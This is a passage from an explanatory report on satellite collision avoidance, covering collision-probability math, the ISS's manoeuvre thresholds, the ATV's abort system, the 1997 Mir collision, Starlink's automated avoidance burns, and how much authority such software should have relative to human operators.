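For satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, NASA recommends that ground staff receive the details early enough for screening and be able to pause or abort the burn. Staff could have most of a day to intervene, compared with the seven seconds the supervisor of the invented cargo aircraft had to veto. Gaps in radio contact matter less with that much time, but a satellite that detected a hazard late could not wait for screening.

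### What the probability measures

The probability of collision (Pc) is the estimated chance that two objects will hit each other. To calculate it, analysts use the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at their closest approach. They combine the uncertainties in both positions into a single probability cloud on that plane, densest at the predicted miss point. Pc is the share of the cloud inside a circle whose radius, *R*, is the sum of the two objects' radii.

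The usual calculation makes several simplifying assumptions, which Pavanello and colleagues list. It treats the objects as spheres that pass each other in a straight line, with normally distributed position errors that are independent of each other. It also ignores uncertainty in their speeds. If the cloud is at least ten times wider than the circle, its density hardly varies within the circle, so analysts can multiply the density there by the circle's area:

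Pc ≈ *R*² ÷ (2*σx* *σy*) × exp[−½(*x*² ÷ *σx*² + *y*² ÷ *σy*²)]

Here *x* and *y* are the predicted miss distances along the two axes of the cloud, and *σx* and *σy* are the standard deviations of the errors.

Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres, the predicted miss is 500 metres along one axis and 100 along the other, and the standard deviations along those axes are 200 and 100 metres. The first factor is then 0.0025 and the exponential is about 0.027, so Pc is about 7 in 100,000.

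If worse tracking made both standard deviations ten times as large, the exponential would rise to 0.96, but the first factor would shrink a hundredfold and Pc would fall to about 2 in 100,000. The satellite would look safer even though its operator knew less, because the other object could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres and would be unlikely to be in the spot the satellite will occupy.

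### When a low number means bad data

In a real conjunction, the cloud usually shrinks as the closest approach gets nearer. If the predicted miss in the example stayed the same throughout, an operator might see this:

| Hours before closest approach | Standard deviations | Pc | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2,000 m and 1,000 m | 2 in 100,000 | Asks for more tracking |
| 36 | 400 m and 200 m | 25 in 100,000 | Plans a burn and sends the new path for screening |
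| 12 | 200 m and 100 m | 7 in 100,000 | Reaches the commitment point and cancels the burn |

An operator who relies only on a collision-probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 will treat a figure below it the same way 120 hours before closest approach as 12 hours before. A low figure is fairly good evidence of a miss at 12 hours, but at 120 hours there is little evidence either way, so the operator still has reason to keep watching. The low figure doesn't justify a manoeuvre either, because a satellite that moves 500 metres to avoid an object whose position is uncertain by two kilometres may well move closer to it.

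NASA tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on. A prediction of an object's orbit usually fails this check if it extends further ahead than the length of time covered by the tracking data used to make it. The operator then needs new observations, which may be delayed because the sensors are also used for other tasks and military needs take priority.

A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. Some missions use a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites move at 3 in 10 million. At 1 in 100,000, the operator in the example would have had to act at all three times, including when the data were too poor to choose a direction. Oktenli proposes instead that software should have less authority to move a satellite when its data are old or its models give conflicting results. It could still request more observations, or make the safest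 manoeuvre that people had approved in advance for such cases. This seems sensible, but somebody would have to set another threshold for how bad the data must be before the restriction applies.

### The space station's rules

The station is a large target, about 140 metres between the furthest points of its solar arrays, and a serious hit could kill its crew. Howorth (2011), in *Human Spaceflight Conjunction Operations*, who led the station's trajectory group in Houston, set out two thresholds. Later accounts of the flight rules by SatNews' *NASA's Orbital Debris News…Dodging Deadly Debris = Duck + Cover* (2014) and in a NASA text reposted by Brewminate add the exceptions:

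| Probability of collision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100,000 ("yellow") | Manoeuvre if this won't significantly disrupt the mission |
| Above 1 in 10,000 ("red") | Manoeuvre unless that would create a greater risk; if no manoeuvre is possible, the crew shelter in their Soyuz capsule |

Lower thresholds would leave less risk but require more manoeuvres. Foster (2001), in *The analytic basis for debris avoidance operations for the International Space Station*, described how to estimate both effects for any chosen threshold. In one such evaluation, which Howorth reproduced, a station that never moved would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being hit each year, given the assumed amount of debris.

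According to Howorth, NASA used a box around the Space Shuttle to decide when to manoeuvre, but judged this method unsuitable for the International Space Station, which operates all year round. By June 2011, the station's controllers had dealt with 781 conjunctions and attempted only 12 manoeuvres. Press reports often contradict Howorth's account by describing a simpler rule. According to *How often does the International Space Station have to dodge space debris?*, the station must manoeuvre if anything enters a "pizza box" around it, roughly 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres.

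Distance can be a misleading guide to collision risk. In April 2011, controllers predicted more than 40 close passes between the space station and a fragment of the satellite Cosmos 2251. One pass, at 2.5 kilometres, had a probability of collision (Pc) of practically zero, while another, at 39.6 kilometres and well outside any "pizza box" screening zone, had a Pc of 1.4 in 10,000. This is probably because air resistance makes a fragment's position along its orbit harder to predict than its height. The nearer pass had 1.3 kilometres of separation in height and the farther one only 0.3. The station changed its speed by half a metre per second to avoid the most dangerous passes.

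### Houston, Moscow and the crew

The trajectory officer in Houston works with US Space Command to assess the risk, as a NASA spokesperson explained in Inverse's *ISS vs. Space junk*. Most of the burns have used engines on Russian modules or cargo ships, so controllers in Moscow have to take part. The thresholds give both control centres an agreed basis for deciding, but the centres did not always work together smoothly in the early years.

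The station's first attempt to avoid debris, in June 1999, went wrong at almost every stage. Bad data produced a false alarm, with a collision probability as high as 1 in 100. More errors occurred when controllers checked the planned burn against other debris, and then the burn failed. Afterwards, Houston and Moscow clarified their procedures, and the Russian side began testing its commands in advance. Under new rules, controllers also treated a collision probability as valid only if several updates agreed reasonably well.

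Howorth wrote that planning a burn with the station's own engines or a docked cargo ship took more than 28 hours. Controllers have since prepared standard manoeuvres for use at short notice. On 27 October 2014, a team in Toulouse moved the station in two hours instead of the previous 24, according to Research Professional News (2014). A shorter lead time lets controllers wait for better data before deciding. They used another prepared burn on 21 December 2022, when a Progress cargo ship fired its thrusters for ten minutes to avoid part of a Russian rocket stage, according to NASA's *Space Station Maneuvers to Avoid Debris After Conjunction Postpones Spacewalk*. Controllers can cancel a burn almost until ignition.

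The crew's main protection is being able to leave in their capsule. In September 2020, two Russians and an American moved close to their Soyuz capsule while American and Russian controllers carried out a two-and-a-half-minute burn, according to *ISS moves to avoid space debris* (2020). The debris passed about 1.4 kilometres away. If a warning comes too late for a burn, the crew wait in the capsule, and controllers can tell them to close hatches between modules to limit a leak.

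The International Space Station has probably made around 40 debris-avoidance burns since 1999. *International Space Station fires thrusters to dodge hunk of space debris* cites a December 2022 NASA analysis that counted 32, and an unofficial tally, *ISS Debris Avoidance over the Years*, had reached 39 by July 2025. The two counts may use different criteria, so the present total is uncertain.

### A cargo ship the crew could stop but not steer

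ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship of about 20 tonnes, was one of the heaviest spacecraft to dock with the station, and last did so in 2014. The station's crew could not fly it by remote control, even in an emergency. ESA required it to remain safe after any two failures, without human help.

The ATV's main computer consisted of three identical machines that checked one another. Since all three ran the same software, a programming error could have affected them all. ESA therefore added a separate safety computer, described in *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (ESA, 2006). This computer had its own sensors, batteries and thrusters, and shared only the propellant. During the approach, it compared the ATV's position and the main computer's performance with stored limits. If it detected danger, it disconnected the main system, moved the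 ATV away and turned it towards the Sun to keep its solar panels working.

The safety computer had only about 15,000 lines of code, out of roughly a million on the whole vehicle. ESA kept the program small so that engineers could test it thoroughly. The program only had to detect a dangerous approach and back the vehicle away, not carry out the docking.

Ground controllers and the station's crew could also trigger this escape. In 2008, the Toulouse control centre tested it on the first ATV while the ship was more than 10,000 miles behind the station, according to Spaceflight Now. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands for the crew: hold, retreat, escape and abort. Escape and abort had the same effect, but abort used independent hardware and software in case the main computers failed.

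The crew watched the approach on a video screen, and controllers sent the ATV over the last few metres only after the crew authorised it. If something went wrong more than 20 metres away, the crew were mainly supposed to report it, because the ground had more data and enough time to decide. Within 20 metres, they were to send the ATV away themselves if it left its approach corridor or its safety system malfunctioned. The ATV would have taken nearly five minutes to cover the last 20 metres at an assumed 7 centimetres per second, giving the crew time to notice a drift and press a button.

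ESA did not rely on the crew to meet its safety requirements for the ATV. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) describes the crew's role as protecting against failures the engineers might have missed. Similarly, the FAA required that the safety of the redesigned 737 MAX no longer depend on how quickly a crew reacted.

### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, a seven-tonne Progress cargo ship hit the Russian space station Mir while the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, was flying the cargo ship by remote control. Progress ships normally docked automatically, using a radar system made in Ukraine. That system became expensive after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russian controllers wanted to know whether a cosmonaut could guide the ship from several kilometres away.

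Tsibliev had already tried this in March. His video picture failed, he broke off the approach, and the ship narrowly missed the station. Controllers suspected that the radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the second attempt, which also left him without measurements of distance and speed. His crewmates were supposed to measure the distance through the windows with handheld lasers, but they could not see the ship when they needed to.

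According to *Collision in Space*, a study of the human factors in the accident, Tsibliev took control when the ship was six kilometres from Mir and approaching at 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge its speed from the size of Mir on his screen, but the station was hard to distinguish from the clouds below. "He couldn't determine accurately from the image that the speed was too high," his crewmate Michael Foale recalled in NASA's *Collision and Recovery*.

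Tsibliev realised the danger at about 250 metres, roughly a minute before impact, and began braking. The ship struck the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second and punctured it. If the braking was steady, the ship was moving at a little over 5 metres per second when he started and needed about 365 metres to stop, so he braked about 20 seconds too late. He also tried to steer the ship below the station. Later simulations showed that the ship might have missed the station if he had not manoeuvred at all, much as the Tupolev at Überlingen would have missed the Boeing by staying level.

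The crew had about 28 minutes before they would have had to abandon Mir. They cut or disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed the hatch after about 11 minutes. Ground controllers could not have helped Tsibliev during the approach, because the collision happened shortly before Mir came back into radio contact, according to a status report from NASA (1997).

*Collision in Space* lists incorrect final manoeuvring among the immediate causes, but there were earlier problems. Tsibliev had last practised on a simulator four months before, and had rested for only two days since. Part of his pay depended on completing planned tasks, which gave him a reason to continue. The usual rules called for crews to abandon a docking if the radar failed more than a kilometre away, yet controllers deliberately switched the radar off and started the test six kilometres away. Tsibliev had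 full authority over the ship, but his superiors had taken away the information he needed to use that authority well.

### When a crew may steer

Soyuz capsules, which still carry crews to the station, normally dock automatically. If the automatic system malfunctions, the crew can take over and fly the capsule themselves, an option that ATV's designers left out.

| | Who can stop it? | Who can steer? |
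|---|---|---|
| Debris avoidance burn | Ground controllers, almost until ignition | Ground controllers |
| ATV docking | Station crew, ground controllers or the safety computer | Only the ATV's own computers |
| Progress test at Mir, 1997 | Mir's commander | Mir's commander |
| Soyuz docking | The capsule's crew | The automatic system, or the crew after a malfunction |

To stop an ATV, an astronaut only had to see that it had left its corridor. Steering a Progress also required a good estimate of its speed and distance, and recent practice. It therefore makes sense to let a crew stop an approach in more situations than they may steer one, provided that stopping is safe. Backing an ATV away from the station usually removed the danger, but cancelling a burn to avoid debris leaves the station on the path that caused the alarm. People on the ground have the latest tracking data, so they should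 decide whether to cancel a burn.

When an ATV retreats after a fault, its cargo is delayed. That is usually tolerable for food and spare parts, but less so for a capsule with people inside and limited supplies. A Soyuz crew who can fly by hand may still be able to dock after a fault that would have sent an ATV away. But they have to maintain a skill they seldom use, and they need working instruments that show how fast they are approaching.

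## Starlink's automatic avoidance manoeuvres

SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit, made more than 1,100 avoidance manoeuvres a day in the six months to May 2026. By comparison, controllers in Houston and Moscow have moved the International Space Station away from debris about 40 times since 1999. Each Starlink satellite plans and carries out its own burns under rules that SpaceX set in advance. The company has published much more about how this works than about whether a person can stop it.

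### From tracking data to a burn

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023), by engineers from NASA, SpaceX and two other organisations, gives the fullest public account of Starlink's automatic avoidance manoeuvres. A SpaceX statement, which Cyprus Shipping News reprinted as *Spacex’s approach to space sustainability and safety* (2022), and later SpaceX pages fill in some of the steps.

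| Step | Who or what does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the satellite's position, using GPS | The satellite | About every 10 minutes |
| Publish its predicted path | SpaceX's ground system | Three times a day in 2022, hourly by 2026 |
| Screen the path against other objects | The US Space Force | Every 8 hours |
| Screen it again on SpaceX's own platform | SpaceX's ground system | Results usually within a minute |
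| Check the path against the warnings and plan any burn | The satellite | About every 10 minutes |
| Fire the thruster | The satellite | Usually within 5 hours of the final plan |

An eight-hour screening cycle is too slow for software that replans every ten minutes. SpaceX solved this by having the Space Force screen a large volume around each satellite, so the warnings cover objects that will pass close by and objects that could become dangerous if the satellite moved. SpaceX uploads these warnings to the satellite, which can then check a new path against them without contacting the ground.

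The onboard software predicts the satellite's path for the next 48 hours. It checks whether the satellite will stay within its assigned box in the constellation, and plans a small burn if it won't. It then compares the resulting path with the uploaded warnings. If it finds a high-risk conjunction, it alters the path and checks again until the path is safe enough. The software fixes routine burns 12 hours ahead, or three hours ahead for satellites that are climbing or descending. After that, only its collision avoidance part may change the plan. A burn sometimes creates a later conjunction, which requires another burn.

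A satellite can also "duck" by turning its thin edge towards the other object, which SpaceX says makes a collision four to ten times less likely.

Hejduk and colleagues consider the label "autonomous" misleading for such a system, because it hardly matters whether the satellite or the ground does the calculations if the two are in constant contact. Starlink satellites maintain that contact by relaying messages to one another by laser. They could therefore receive a veto at almost any time, unlike the isolated spacecraft for which Baker and Phillips thought automation necessary.

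### What the human operators do

SpaceX staffs a 24-hour telephone line for other satellite operators, and urgent emails page the people on duty, according to SpaceX's *Satellite Operators*. By default, the Starlink satellite is responsible for moving. If the other operator would rather move its own satellite, SpaceX can command the Starlink satellite not to manoeuvre for that conjunction.

People also have a larger role in keeping satellites away from crewed stations. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes a keep-out zone extending 5 kilometres above and below each station, 40 kilometres to either side and 1,000 kilometres ahead and behind. SpaceX plans new satellites' climbs weeks in advance to avoid these zones. If a station changes its orbit unexpectedly, the software alerts the operators, who replan the climb, preferably by starting it earlier.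 They may have to act quickly, because a station that raises its orbit by one kilometre will be more than 1,000 kilometres from its expected position a week later.

SpaceX has not disclosed whether anyone reviews an ordinary avoidance burn before the satellite makes it, whether its operators can veto a burn on their own initiative, how late they could do so, or how often they have. In 2019, when the fleet was small, SpaceX's David Goldstein told a conference that controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. It is not public whether they still do. The plan for a joint experiment with NASA in 2024 gave human monitors "kill switches", but that does not show that operators have them in everyday operations.

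According to public sources, a Starlink satellite decides on a burn by itself and sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. SpaceX includes planned burns in the paths it publishes, so its staff could see many of them in advance, but there is no public evidence that the satellite waits for their approval. DLR also names SpaceX as an operator that has automated the decision to manoeuvre.

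### One manoeuvre every 76 seconds

SpaceX (2026) reported in a filing of 1 July 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses the satellites, that they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of these, a rate of about 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, a rate of about 46. A satellite moves if the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or if it meets additional criteria based on miss distance, which SpaceX does not specify.

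Earlier filings show how much both the threshold and the counts have changed:

| Six months to | Threshold | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | About 3,300 |
| May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| May 2024 | 1 in 1 million | About 50,000 |
| November 2024 | 1 in 1 million | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million, plus miss distance | 207,152 |

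Starlink's count of avoidance manoeuvres nearly tripled between the periods before and after the last change in threshold, as Advanced Television reported in *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The lower threshold makes it hard to draw conclusions about the orbital environment, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, so the increase doesn't show that orbit had become three times as dangerous.

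The latest increase of 39 per cent is easier to interpret because the probability threshold stayed the same. Fleet growth explains part of it, and the miss-distance criteria may explain another part, depending on when SpaceX introduced them. Encounters with certain satellites have also become more frequent. Honghu-2, a Chinese test satellite, accounted for 1,143 manoeuvres in the previous filing, as Bela reported in the South China Morning Post, and 1,740 in the latest.

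### A conjunction that only Starlink would dodge

In the previous section's worked example, the probability of collision was about 7 in 100,000 twelve hours before the closest approach. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 cancelled the burn. A Starlink satellite would have moved, because that probability is more than 200 times its threshold. Ducking would not have been enough, because even a tenfold reduction would leave the probability at 7 in a million, still more than 20 times the threshold.

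Turning the probability formula around gives the predicted miss distance at which a satellite stops moving:

*x* = *σx* × √(2 ln[*R*² ÷ (2 *σx* *σy* *P*)] − *y*² ÷ *σy*²)

Here *P* is the threshold and the other symbols mean the same as before. The example has a combined radius of 10 metres, standard deviations of 200 and 100 metres, and a miss of 100 metres along the second axis. With these values, an operator using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move for any *x* below about 470 metres, and Starlink would move for any *x* below about 830 metres. Starlink's threshold is more than 300 times stricter, but the distance less than doubles because the probability falls steeply at the edge of the cloud.

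With poor tracking, the two rules differ much more. If the standard deviations are 2,000 and 1,000 metres, the collision probability cannot reach 1 in 10,000, so the conventional operator would not move even for a predicted direct hit. Starlink would move for anything predicted to pass within about 5.9 kilometres. Its threshold largely avoids treating uncertainty as safety, but it leads to many burns that may do little good.

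Nearly all the burns avoid objects that would have missed anyway. If all 207,152 encounters had been exactly at the threshold, ignoring every one of them would have caused 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure is probably higher, since some encounters must have been well above the threshold, but SpaceX doesn't publish the distribution. The extra burns are still reasonable if each uses few resources, because a single collision could scatter debris through the whole constellation.

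### Sixty metres with five hours to go

SpaceX argues for acting without approval in *Stargaze*, its January 2026 announcement of a new tracking system. The system spots passing objects with nearly 30,000 star trackers, small cameras that satellites carry to work out which way they are facing. It records about 30 million sightings a day. Conventional sensors typically observe an object only a few times a day.

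In late 2025, SpaceX expected another operator's satellite to pass about 9,000 metres from one of its own. That operator was not sharing its planned path. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and sent new warnings, and within an hour of detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance burn. SpaceX argues that the outcome might have been different if observations had been less frequent, screening had been slower or human approval had been required.

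The first two claims are convincing. The Space Force screens every eight hours, so its next warning could have come after the satellites had passed each other. The claim about human approval is weaker. Suppose detecting the manoeuvre took half an hour and planning the burn took another hour, leaving three and a half hours. To shift by one kilometre in that time, the satellite would have to change its speed by about 26 millimetres per second. If somebody then took half an hour to approve the burn, the change would have to be about 31 millimetres per second. At the rate SpaceX gives for raising its satellites' orbits, 4.7 kilometres a day, that delay would lengthen the burn from about 15 minutes to 17.

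So five hours is enough for human approval if the person is already on duty and has the data on screen, but not if the operator's analysts need a day to assemble a plan. Approval can also fail because the person never sees the warning. In September 2019, a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept an operator from seeing that the risk of a collision with a European satellite had risen, The Space Review reported. SpaceX had disabled automatic avoidance on that Starlink satellite, which was outside its operational orbit, and the European Space Agency moved its own satellite instead. When a burn needs approval, a missed page leaves the satellite on its collision course, whereas a burn that a person can only veto would still go ahead.

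If people had to approve every burn, the quality of their reviews would be a more serious obstacle than the cost. At the present rate of about 1,140 burns a day, with ten minutes for each review, SpaceX would need eight people on duty at all times, far fewer than the 70 remote agents Waymo employs for its taxis. Each person would judge 48 burns in an eight-hour shift, so if one plan in 1,000 were bad, a reviewer would see one about every 21 shifts. That is very close to the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The reviewers would also rely mostly on the same tracking data as the software, so they would miss many of the errors that come from bad data.

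Reviewing a small share of the burns is more realistic. If the software referred one in 100 to a person, people would review about 11 a day and could spend an hour on each where time allowed. SpaceX's example shows that making the software wait for an answer would be risky, but it doesn't rule out asking a person.

### When a threshold becomes permission

Oktenli objects to using collision probability alone to authorise a satellite's manoeuvre. In his description, software receives a warning, calculates a probability, compares it with a threshold and plans a burn. Although each step looks reasonable, if the software may then fire the thruster, whoever chose the threshold has also granted permission to manoeuvre, perhaps without realising it. Two conjunctions with the same probability can call for different responses, for example if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or a satellite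 short of fuel.

He would separate three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain that is. The decision layer compares responses and their drawbacks. The authority layer sets which kinds of manoeuvre the software may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can veto them or withdraw the permission. Starlink's software has the first two in some form, since it tests several paths before choosing one. Its authority to manoeuvre seems to follow directly from the threshold and the miss-distance criteria, although SpaceX may have unpublished internal limits.

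SpaceX's own record gives Oktenli's argument some support. The company presented its lower thresholds as more cautious, and they were, but they also let the satellites manoeuvre far more often without human approval. SpaceX reports the threshold to the FCC, and NASA's conjunction specialists had reviewed the avoidance system by 2022, so "silently" would be the wrong word for how this happened. SpaceX has not made public who in the company can change the threshold or what they have to check first.

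Oktenli's main rule is that a machine's authority should narrow as its evidence gets worse. A failed communication channel, or doubt about whether the other satellite can manoeuvre, would reduce what the software may do, just as old data would. Lack of time should not give it wider discretion. Oktenli proposes this rule in an essay and reports no trials of it, in orbit or in simulation. He also gives no figures for how quickly the authority should narrow.

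The late-2025 event is the best argument against Oktenli's criteria. The other operator had shared no plans, its intentions were unclear, and the new track rested on a short run of observations. By his criteria, the software should have had less authority than usual when the satellite most needed to move. Narrowing its authority would also have carried a risk, because a satellite that waits for better evidence stays on its present path. A mistaken burn usually does little harm. It uses some propellant and shifts the satellite slightly, along a path that the software has already checked against known objects. MCAS, by contrast, needed tight limits because a mistaken activation pushed an airliner towards the ground.

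Oktenli accepts that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous. He would let people authorise minor, reversible adjustments in advance, along with a safe response for when data are poor. SpaceX could fairly answer that its satellites already do much the same. The disagreement is about larger moves and cases where the other operator's intentions are unclear, for which Oktenli wants stronger evidence, coordination or fresh approval. In a case like the one in 2025, the software could alert a person at once and make the burn at the last efficient moment unless that person stopped it. This would reduce safety only slightly and give the operator time to telephone the other company.

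The two sides would also count failures differently. SpaceX's latest filing lists 22 "outages", meaning conjunctions in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites with too little screening or path data | 5 |
| Outages of Space-Track, the website that delivers the warnings | 3 |
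| Manoeuvring satellites with inaccurate or missing path data | 2 |

Five of the 12 tracking cases involved a single object, RBSP A, which is hard to track because it has an elongated orbit and long booms. SpaceX treats all 22 cases as shortfalls. Oktenli might consider it proper for a satellite to stay put when predictions keep changing. Both views are defensible, because nobody could tell at the time whether moving would have made a collision more or less likely. Human approval would hardly have helped in any of these cases, though better data might have helped in most.

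### The risk that remains

Some collision risk remains even when every manoeuvre works. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million. The risk left after a single manoeuvre is negligible, but he expects the fleet to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, and to be making more than a million a year by 2030. Lewis praises SpaceX's work but thinks one of its working satellites will be in a collision "in spite of all those maneuvers".

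If the conjunctions are independent, the chance of at least one collision in *n* manoeuvres, each leaving a risk *p*, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of a million manoeuvres leaves a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision is 63 per cent. But Lewis's figure for the remaining risk is higher than the level at which Starlink satellites now move. If each burn brought the risk down to just 3 in 10 million, the result would be 26 per cent, and it would be lower still if most burns take the satellite well clear. Both calculations also leave out some risks that would raise the total: objects too small to track, satellites that have lost control, and the many conjunctions that fall just below the threshold for a burn. The 63 per cent figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up, but it is not a forecast.

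Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts the probabilities themselves. He told Pultarova that nobody can predict how changing air drag will affect a satellite's path, so satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel. The 5.9-kilometre result above shows how that can happen. Raising the threshold would address his complaint by saving fuel, but it would worsen Lewis's by leaving more risk. More accurate tracking could reduce both problems, which is a better argument for Stargaze than the one about human approval.

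Sgobba also points out that doubling the number of satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. An operator can space out its own satellites, so manoeuvres need not increase as fast. But SpaceX has applied to expand from about 10,000 satellites to 100,000, and other companies are launching large fleets too. Sgobba wants regulators to ask, before they license a constellation, how many manoeuvres it will need each year and whether its satellites carry enough fuel and automation to make them. SpaceX wants the FCC to make other operators report as it does. Few of them have to report this way, so nobody can yet tell whether 22 failures in six months is a good record.

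## When two operators' satellites may both move

When a Starlink satellite dodges a dead rocket stage, only one of the two objects can change course. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may move it too, and the two manoeuvres can cancel each other out. In a hypothetical case, satellite B will pass 100 metres above satellite A. A's software plans a one-kilometre climb, which would put A 900 metres above B's published path. B's software also plans a one-kilometre climb, which would put B 1,100 metres above A's published path. Each plan looks safe on its own, but if both satellites climb, they still pass 100 metres apart.

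A rule that the upper satellite climbs and the lower one descends would help, but tracking errors are often larger than 100 metres, so the operators may disagree about which satellite is higher. A may also have debris beneath it. Hejduk and colleagues point out that even if the operators agree on which satellite dodges, the other might make a routine orbit correction at the same time and steer into the first one's new path.

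They write that a "very similar" scenario led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is doubtful, because the Russian satellite was defunct and could not have manoeuvred. The collision still shows what is at stake, since it produced about 2,000 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres, according to Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*.

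### Aeolus and OneWeb

In 2019, SpaceX was lowering two of its first Starlink satellites to test their propulsion. One of them, Starlink 44, came down from its intended 550 kilometres to about 310, close to the orbit of ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus, The Space Review reported. Public statements by ESA and SpaceX give this sequence:

| Date | Probability of collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
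| 28 August | 1 in 50,000 | ESA and SpaceX exchange emails, and SpaceX has no plan to move |
| 29 August | Above 1 in 10,000 | ESA prepares a burn that would raise Aeolus by 350 metres |
| 1 September | About 1 in 1,000 | ESA decides to go ahead and sends the commands |
| 2 September | | Aeolus fires its thrusters half an orbit before the predicted encounter |

SpaceX said that on 28 August both sides had considered a manoeuvre unnecessary. ESA wrote again as the risk rose, but the fault in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the messages. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen them, the two sides would have worked out which satellite should move.

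ESA therefore had to act on an answer that SpaceX had given when the risk was about 50 times lower. ESA's burn worked because Starlink 44, whose automatic avoidance was off, stayed on its path. If the automation had been on, ESA could not have inferred from the lack of a reply what the satellite was going to do.

The same question came up in spring 2021, but this time the two companies were in contact. OneWeb, a British internet company, had just launched 36 satellites from Russia, and they had to climb through Starlink's orbits to reach their own at 1,200 kilometres. The US military reportedly warned that one of them had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting a Starlink satellite, with a predicted miss distance of 58 metres. OneWeb moved its satellite, and SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite.

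OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had switched the system off and could do nothing to avoid a collision. SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. It also said the probability of a collision had never passed the threshold for a manoeuvre and the satellites would have missed each other anyway.

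The last claim is hard to reconcile with a 1.3 per cent warning, although estimates from different tracking sources can differ widely and new data can lower a high figure within hours. Whichever account is right, switching off the automation made sense because the Starlink satellite would then hold its course, and OneWeb would have to plan only for its own satellite's manoeuvre.

### Agreeing in advance who moves

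Under the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* that NASA and SpaceX announced in March 2021, Starlink satellites move to avoid NASA's spacecraft, and NASA keeps to its planned path unless SpaceX tells it otherwise. NASA also has a duty to hold course, because the Starlink satellite plans its burn around the path that NASA has published.

NASA's spacecraft still have to manoeuvre for their own purposes. Hejduk and colleagues say NASA includes these burns in its ephemerides at least 24 hours ahead and sticks to them. Under the agreement, both sides promise only "reasonable efforts". If NASA needs an unscreened burn at shorter notice, it is to contact SpaceX, with at least eight hours' warning of an emergency change. That should be enough time for satellites that replan every ten minutes. The agreement also allows for cases where a Starlink satellite cannot dodge, for instance after a propulsion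 fault, and NASA would have to move instead.

Hejduk and colleagues judge the arrangement effective, although SpaceX makes all the manoeuvres and NASA gives up some freedom to change its plans. It would not work between Starlink and another large constellation that also moved its satellites by default, because both satellites would manoeuvre.

When satellites pass through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own, SpaceX divides responsibility for moving by time, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The transiting satellite's operator is responsible while the encounter is still a long way off, and SpaceX takes over closer to it. SpaceX can still act if the first operator fails to move or only partly removes the risk. If each operator failed in one encounter out of 100, for unrelated reasons, both would fail in one out of 10,000. In practice some failures would coincide, because poor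 tracking data could mislead both operators.

The method also saves the operators from talking each time. But it seems to require the transiting satellite not to change course once Starlink's turn begins, or both satellites could again manoeuvre at the same time. SpaceX does not state in its public description how many hours before the encounter responsibility passes to Starlink.

SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. It says other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times outside its agreements with other operators. It cannot reliably count the moves made under those agreements because the operators no longer need to tell each other about every move.

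### Claiming a conjunction

NASA's Starling mission gave engineers a reason to look for a more general method. Its four small satellites plan their own manoeuvres, as Starlink's do, and the original launch plan would have put them in the middle of the Starlink constellation. NASA had the altitude raised, but the satellites still flew at the edge of Starlink's highest orbits.

Newman and Hejduk (2024) explain in *Automating Maneuvers* why the usual screening was too slow for two such fleets. With rounds eight hours apart, an operator has to submit a planned burn 16 hours in advance in case the plan misses a round. Suppose the rounds are at 8 am, 4 pm and midnight. If a Starlink satellite decides at 9 am to burn at 2 pm, with the usual five hours' notice, it will have moved before the plan can be screened at 4 pm. If a Starling satellite does the same, neither operator knows the other's plan.

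For the Starling 1.5 extended mission, NASA, SpaceX and their partners built a service that screens a new path in under a minute. An operator can submit a path as a possibility, as a plan that takes effect only if the screening finds no serious conjunction, or as a firm intention regardless of the result.

At first, the partners expected operators to use the second option, so that the service would hold only safe paths. They dropped the idea because the service would check each new file against those it already held, so whoever updated last would have to resolve any conflict. An operator could avoid work by updating less often, and one that submitted even a harmless correction for air drag could end up having to make a burn.

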